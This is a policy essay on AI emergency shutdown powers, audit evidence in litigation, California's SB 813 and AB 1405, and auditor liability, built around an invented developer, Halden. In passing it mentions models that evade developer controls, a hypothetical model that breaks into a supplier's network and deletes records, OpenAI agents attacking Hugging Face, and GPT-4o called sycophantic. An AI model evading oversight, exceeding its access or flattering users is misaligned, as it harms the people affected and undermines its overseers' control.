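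Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would broaden incident reporting and add civil penalties for near misses. If the penalties punish companies for having a near miss rather than for hiding one, engineers will have a reason not to record it. By contrast, American aviation regulators normally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

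California may legislate sooner than Congress. Engadget reported in December on a proposed Assure Act for the state. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on the November recommendations once in office. The recommendations would have the state set minimum safety standards itself, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would also need a procedure for shutting down their own models, and an outsider would verify that procedure.

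The shutdown power would be a last resort. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. On that reading, California could not shut down Halden's model if Halden agreed to run the missing test, but it could presumably penalize Halden for breaking a state standard that required the test.

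### How narrow the trigger should be

Anthropic's draft bill would set a much higher bar. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

A narrow trigger protects companies from officials who want to punish a critic or favor a competitor, and it tells developers in advance what to avoid. But Halden's missing test would not meet it, because the lack of a test doesn't show that a biological risk is imminent, even though the test is how anyone would discover one. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.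 The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic, which would be subject to the bill, calls its proposals sensible. A better version would keep the high bar for a long halt and add a lower one for ordering a test or a temporary restriction.

Political misuse is a real concern. In November, the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI center, an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). An official who can halt any model could use that power to extract favors from its developer, or could ignore a serious finding about a friendly company. Publishing audit findings makes both harder, because if the auditor has recorded a grade before the official decides, everyone can see when the decision doesn't match it.

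Lawmakers have considered giving this power to other bodies. A bipartisan bill proposed in July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). A Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for developers, but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Florida was seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

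### Emergency orders

In an emergency, a regulator may have to act before the company can argue its case. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs used the phrase "serious and immediate danger", which appears in the SAFE AI Act outline, to describe when the government could stop a model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The Bureau of AI, which publishes guidance for corporate risk managers, points out that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough.

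Coal mining law shows how to write a usable trigger. Since 1977, federal inspectors of surface mines have had to stop work immediately when they find an imminent danger to the public. The law defines this as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before the operator can correct it. This definition is more useful than a word such as "serious" because it compares how soon harm could occur with how long a correction would take. For an AI model, officials would ask whether serious harm could reasonably be expected before the developer could test or repair it. A model that is breaking into hospital networks would clearly qualify. Halden's model would not qualify on the evidence of June 1, but it might after failing the biological test.

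The Supreme Court rejected mine operators' argument that stopping work without a prior hearing was unconstitutional in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), partly because the law provided for quick review afterwards. An operator could ask for temporary relief and had to receive an answer within five days.

Fast review also limits the damage from a wrongful halt. At the earlier rate, halting Halden's model by mistake costs $200 million over 30 days, but about $33 million if a reviewer ends the halt after five. An emergency order should therefore expire after a short fixed period unless the regulator can justify it to an independent judge.

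An order to halt a model works only if someone can carry it out. Halden may be able to switch off its own servers in minutes, but not a copy of the model running on a customer's computers. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent cases needs time to switch to something else. Auditors can check in advance whether a halt is practical by making Halden rehearse a shutdown and timing it. The rehearsal should also identify the customers who would need a few hours' notice.

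### Appeals against halts, and against inaction

In less urgent cases, a company should be able to respond before an order takes effect. It might dispute whether it missed a test, the grade the auditor gave the fault, or the choice of remedy. These disputes need different reviewers. A technical panel could settle whether two models are similar enough to share a test result, while a judge is better placed to decide whether a halt is disproportionate.

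Nursing homes normally get at least 15 days' notice of a sanction such as a refusal to pay for new residents, or two days if residents are in immediate jeopardy. A home can challenge the inspectors' findings informally and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, but most sanctions take effect in the meantime, so a home can't delay a correction by appealing. The same rule would be fair to AI developers if hearings were quick, but much less so if a developer had to wait a year to overturn a halt, because competitors would have taken its customers by then.

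Usually only the developer can appeal a regulator's decision. Halden can challenge an order to withdraw its model, but a person whom the model endangers may not know that the regulator considered an order and decided against it. Regulators have a reason to do nothing, because they know that a wrongful halt will bring a lawsuit, while a missed danger may never come to light.

The respond-or-explain duty can correct some of this if it also applies to the regulator. When an auditor reports a serious fault, the regulator could have ten days to order a remedy or give written reasons for declining. Only dangerous technical details would be kept secret. The US Secretary of Transportation already has to answer accident investigators this way, but has 90 days to do so. At Halden, an official who decided to leave the untested model on sale would have to sign a written explanation.

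## Audit results in court

People harmed by a dangerous model can still sue if a regulator leaves it on sale. An audit report may help either side, even if no statute required the company to act on it. Plaintiffs can use a bad finding to show that the company knew of a danger, and the company can use a good one to support its claim that it took reasonable care.

### A bad finding as proof of knowledge

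Suppose an auditor of the invented AI developer Halden reports three late safety tests in February and recommends a software lock. Halden does nothing. In June an employee uses another untested model, which breaks into a supplier's network and deletes its records. To win a negligence case, the supplier must prove that Halden failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The February report helps the supplier because it shows that Halden knew untested models were reaching employees and had a practical way to prevent it.

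How the supplier can use the report depends on what it wants to prove. American courts limit the use of hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. The limit does not apply if the supplier offers the report only to show that Halden received a warning. To prove that the tests were late, the supplier may need the original logs or the auditor's testimony.

An ignored warning can also raise the damages. In California, a jury may add punitive damages if clear and convincing evidence shows that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. A report that reached Halden's board would therefore hurt the company more in court than one that only an engineer read.

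Plaintiffs already base lawsuits on AI companies' internal warnings. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI in June 2026 of suppressing internal warnings. Seven earlier lawsuits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). These are allegations, and the warnings they describe did not come from third-party audits.

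Audit recommendations could easily serve the same purpose. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records in case of a lawsuit. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covers records of any concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing models, and warns of court sanctions if OpenAI fails to preserve them.

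California's auditor registration law, AB 1405, will make some reports more useful to plaintiffs. According to the text in CalMatters, an auditor must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. A plaintiff could compare those measures with what the company did.

Federal and California rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. This protects companies that may worry a repair will look like an admission. If Halden installed the lock in July, the supplier couldn't use that to prove Halden was careless in June, but it could still use the February warning.

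### A good finding as proof of care

Halden can also use a favorable audit in its defense. The audit will carry more weight if it was recent, covered the control that failed and relied on evidence the auditor checked independently. AB 1405 requires auditors to state what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access, so a plaintiff can see those gaps too.

Meeting an accepted standard does not guarantee that a defendant will win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer that passes an audit against a weak industry standard could lose for the same reason.

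Evidence of care also helps less in a product liability case, where a manufacturer can be liable for some defects however careful it was. Courts are still deciding when AI software counts as a product.

### How California dropped the liability presumption

The first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers of AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

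This defense would have protected anyone using the product as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified driving software but keeps its cars on the road. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. A plaintiff could have overcome this presumption with admissible evidence to the contrary, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption covered only developers, so the car company in the example would have lost its protection.

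| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Certification creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | No special effect |
| July 2026 amendments | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026, final Act | An audit is relevant but not conclusive, and no company has to hire an IVO |

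The presumption might have changed less than its name suggests. People who sue for negligence already have to prove a lack of care, and contrary evidence could have rebutted the presumption. It would have mattered most to victims who had little evidence because the developer held the records, and it might have led them to accept smaller settlements.

The final version of the clause, published by GovBuddy, applies when someone claims that an AI system caused harm and an audit followed a standard identified under the Act. The fact that the audit took place is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't favor either side, so both Halden and the supplier could rely on it. The auditor doesn't have to be an IVO, the kind designated by the state. Failing to meet one of the Act's standards does not by itself make a company liable.

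SB 813, which creates a voluntary framework, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). Other California laws can still require audits. The day after signing SB 813, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

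### The dispute over legal protection

Companies that agree to an audit have to pay for it and may create evidence against themselves. Supporters of legal protection wanted to encourage them to volunteer by offering a presumption in their favor. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, said the bill combined "legal risk mitigation" with business incentives, according to the Senate floor analysis of January 2026. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that the original bill would encourage companies to meet up-to-date safety requirements, because independent experts could revise standards as the technology changed. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the predictability of voluntary certification, but urged caution about who would do the certifying.

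Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations would qualify. It had a stake in the answer because it hoped to become a certifier itself.

The main opponents of the protection were consumer lawyers, advocacy groups and the Judiciary Committee's analysts. They were objecting to a complete defense, so their arguments apply less strongly to the presumption that replaced it. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good safety standard. A coalition including the Children's Advocacy Institute said that developers would have less reason to make products safe if victims had to bear the losses.

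Under a presumption, audits could reduce harm and still leave victims with larger losses. In an invented example, Halden's products cause $50 million of harm a year and victims recover 40% of it, leaving them with $30 million in losses. A presumption then cuts the share they recover to 25%. If the audits prevent a tenth of the harm, $45 million remains, and victims bear about $34 million of it. The audits would have to prevent a fifth of the harm to keep the victims' losses at $30 million.

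The committee's analysts also predicted a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for clients. Polluting plants in Gujarat sought out lenient auditors just to satisfy a regulator. If a certificate also helped win lawsuits, AI companies would have an even stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. The original bill had weak safeguards against this, since certifiers would have audited their own independence and reported the result to the attorney general.

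Industry groups opposed the bill for different reasons. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general had the technical expertise to choose certifiers. By January 2026, after lawmakers had removed the presumption, the trade group TechNet complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

TechNet had a point, because the final Act offers companies little legal reward for hiring an IVO. The remaining incentive is mainly the trust of customers and government buyers. The Judiciary Committee's analysts thought that might be enough, although nobody will know until the state has designated some IVOs. But a stronger presumption would be risky while companies choose their own certifiers. If an independent body assigned the certifiers and re-checked their work, a presumption limited to the faults the certifiers had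 examined would be easier to defend.

### False statements about an audit

A company can break the law by misdescribing an audit even if its product harms nobody. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. If Halden advertised that an audit had found its controls effective but left out the late tests, the commission could argue that the advertisement was deceptive.

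The commission has applied this rule to AI testing. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The company agreed to stop making such claims unless it had reliable tests to support them.

Investors have separate protections. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for a share offering, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. If Halden told investors "we believe our safety controls comply with the law", it could be liable for omitting that its auditor had concluded the opposite. Fraud is harder to prove because investors must show that executives knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true. An audit report addressed to those executives could help show this.

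Certifiers can deceive people too. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said it rechecked each site every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

A 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have banned AI auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law does not list this among an auditor's duties, though it requires a signed statement that the audit followed the law. Under SB 813, the state must consider false statements in audit reports when it decides whether to suspend an IVO. Victims of a dishonest report can still sue for fraud, but they would have to prove that the auditor intended to deceive.

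### When records of faults invite lawsuits

A company that fears lawsuits may have its lawyers commission an investigation to keep the results confidential, but this often fails if the company would have needed the report anyway. After a 2019 data breach, Capital One's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant, but a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and had shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. A compulsory AI audit would be even harder to keep confidential, since the law would require it whether or not anyone planned to sue.

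Companies have also asked courts to protect candid safety reviews from disclosure. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect routine reviews carried out before an accident. It reasoned that the desire to avoid accidents and the resulting lawsuits already gives companies a good reason to conduct them.

Lawmakers have sometimes protected reports when courts would not. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can use the facts its investigators collected. From 1993, more than twenty states protected companies' environmental audits by keeping them confidential, waiving penalties or both. The Environmental Protection Agency opposed the confidentiality rules because they could hide evidence of pollution from regulators and the public.

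The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Under its policy, a company normally has 21 days to report a violation and 60 days to correct it, and must also prevent a recurrence. Violations that cause serious harm don't qualify. If the company found the violation through a systematic audit or management system and meets the other conditions, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation another way, the agency cuts that part by 75%. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

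The evidence is mixed on the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared these disclosures with violations that the agency found itself. Companies mostly disclosed minor problems, more often missing paperwork than pollution. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after recent enforcement action, or if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Short and Toffel later found that facilities which disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But those facilities had volunteered, so they may have been more willing to improve anyway.

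A similar policy could work in Illinois if the state kept checking companies that disclosed nothing. If Halden found its own late tests and reported them within 21 days, the attorney general could waive the penalty as long as Halden installed the lock within 60 days. Halden shouldn't get the waiver if the yearly audit found the tests first, just as the EPA's policy excludes violations found through legally required monitoring. Halden would then have a reason to check its logs before the auditor arrived.

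Reduced government penalties would not remove a company's main fear, because victims could still sue. Letting them sue is reasonable, since a supplier whose records Halden's model deleted has still lost them. Keeping audit findings out of court would encourage more candor, but it could also deprive victims of the only evidence an outsider has collected.

### Who can sue a careless auditor

An auditor is normally liable to its client, which can sue for breach of contract or negligence but has little reason to sue over a lenient report. Outsiders have more reason to sue, but accounting cases show that it can be hard for them to win.

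In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an accounting firm's report approving the books of an insolvent rubber importer. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim, fearing liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". It let a fraud claim continue because a jury might conclude that the auditors did not genuinely believe their own report.

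California adopted a somewhat broader rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors had lost money on Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt shortly after the audit firm Arthur Young approved its accounts. The investors' expert found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit, and a jury awarded them about $4.3 million. The state's Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Others can sue over a careless false statement only if the auditor knew that they, or a small group they belonged to, would rely on the report in a particular kind of transaction.

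Under the *Bily* rule, a hospital that bought Halden's model after reading a public audit summary would probably have no negligence claim against the auditor for its financial losses. It would have a better chance if the auditor had written the report to help that hospital decide whether to buy it. A court might treat compulsory public audits differently, since their purpose is to inform outsiders, but no court has ruled on this for AI audits.

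People with physical injuries may have a stronger case. The plaintiff in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969) had slipped in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. A California appeals court let her sue Hearst, the magazine's publisher, for negligent misrepresentation, although Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes.

Europe faced the same issue after a French company, PIP, filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that whether patients could sue the certifier depended on national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Notified bodies under the AI Act could face similar claims if they certify a dangerous system carelessly.

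California's new laws do not settle what an AI auditor owes victims. AB 1405 lets the state discipline an auditor but does not set rules on damages. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups said auditors should face legal consequences for negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also wanted courts and the public to be able to rely on audit reports. That will be difficult if the public can't sue over a careless report.

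### Insurance and liability caps

Liability can make auditors more careful, but caps and insurance can weaken this effect. Suppose checking every test log would cost Halden's auditor $300,000. Skipping the check creates a 1% chance of missing a fault that leads to an $80 million judgment against the auditor, an expected loss of $800,000.

| Auditor's position | Average cost of skipping the check | Cheaper choice |
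|---|---|---|
| Must pay the full judgment and can afford it | $800,000 | Check |
| A law caps its liability at $10 million | $100,000 | Skip |
| No cap, but the firm is worth only $20 million | $200,000 | Skip |
| Fully insured, with the same premium for every auditor | $0 | Skip |
| Fully insured, with a $350,000 discount for checking the logs | $350,000 | Check |

A small auditor may behave as if its liability were capped even when the law sets no cap. Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that victims receive some money. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability, but AB 1405 does not require insurance. An insurer can also improve audits if it inspects the auditor's work and charges careless firms more. Setting premiums may be difficult at first because insurers have few past claims to base them on.

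American accounting offers some evidence that lower liability makes auditors less cautious. Investors could once sometimes collect an entire judgment from an auditor that was only partly at fault. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally limited an auditor's liability to its share of the blame, unless it had knowingly broken the law. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) studied companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were less likely to have warned of possible failure after the change than before it. Other changes in those years may explain part of the difference.

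Unlimited liability could drive small auditors out of a field that already has too few, or make them fill their reports with so many warnings that readers miss the serious ones. A nonprofit that charges developers nothing would have an especially strong reason to stop auditing.

A cap on liability can cover ordinary mistakes without protecting reckless auditors. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed, Germany raised the cap for auditors of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. For Halden's auditor, the cap would have to exceed $30 million to make checking the logs cheaper than skipping them. The auditor would also need enough of its own money at risk, or an insurance premium that depends on whether it checks the logs.
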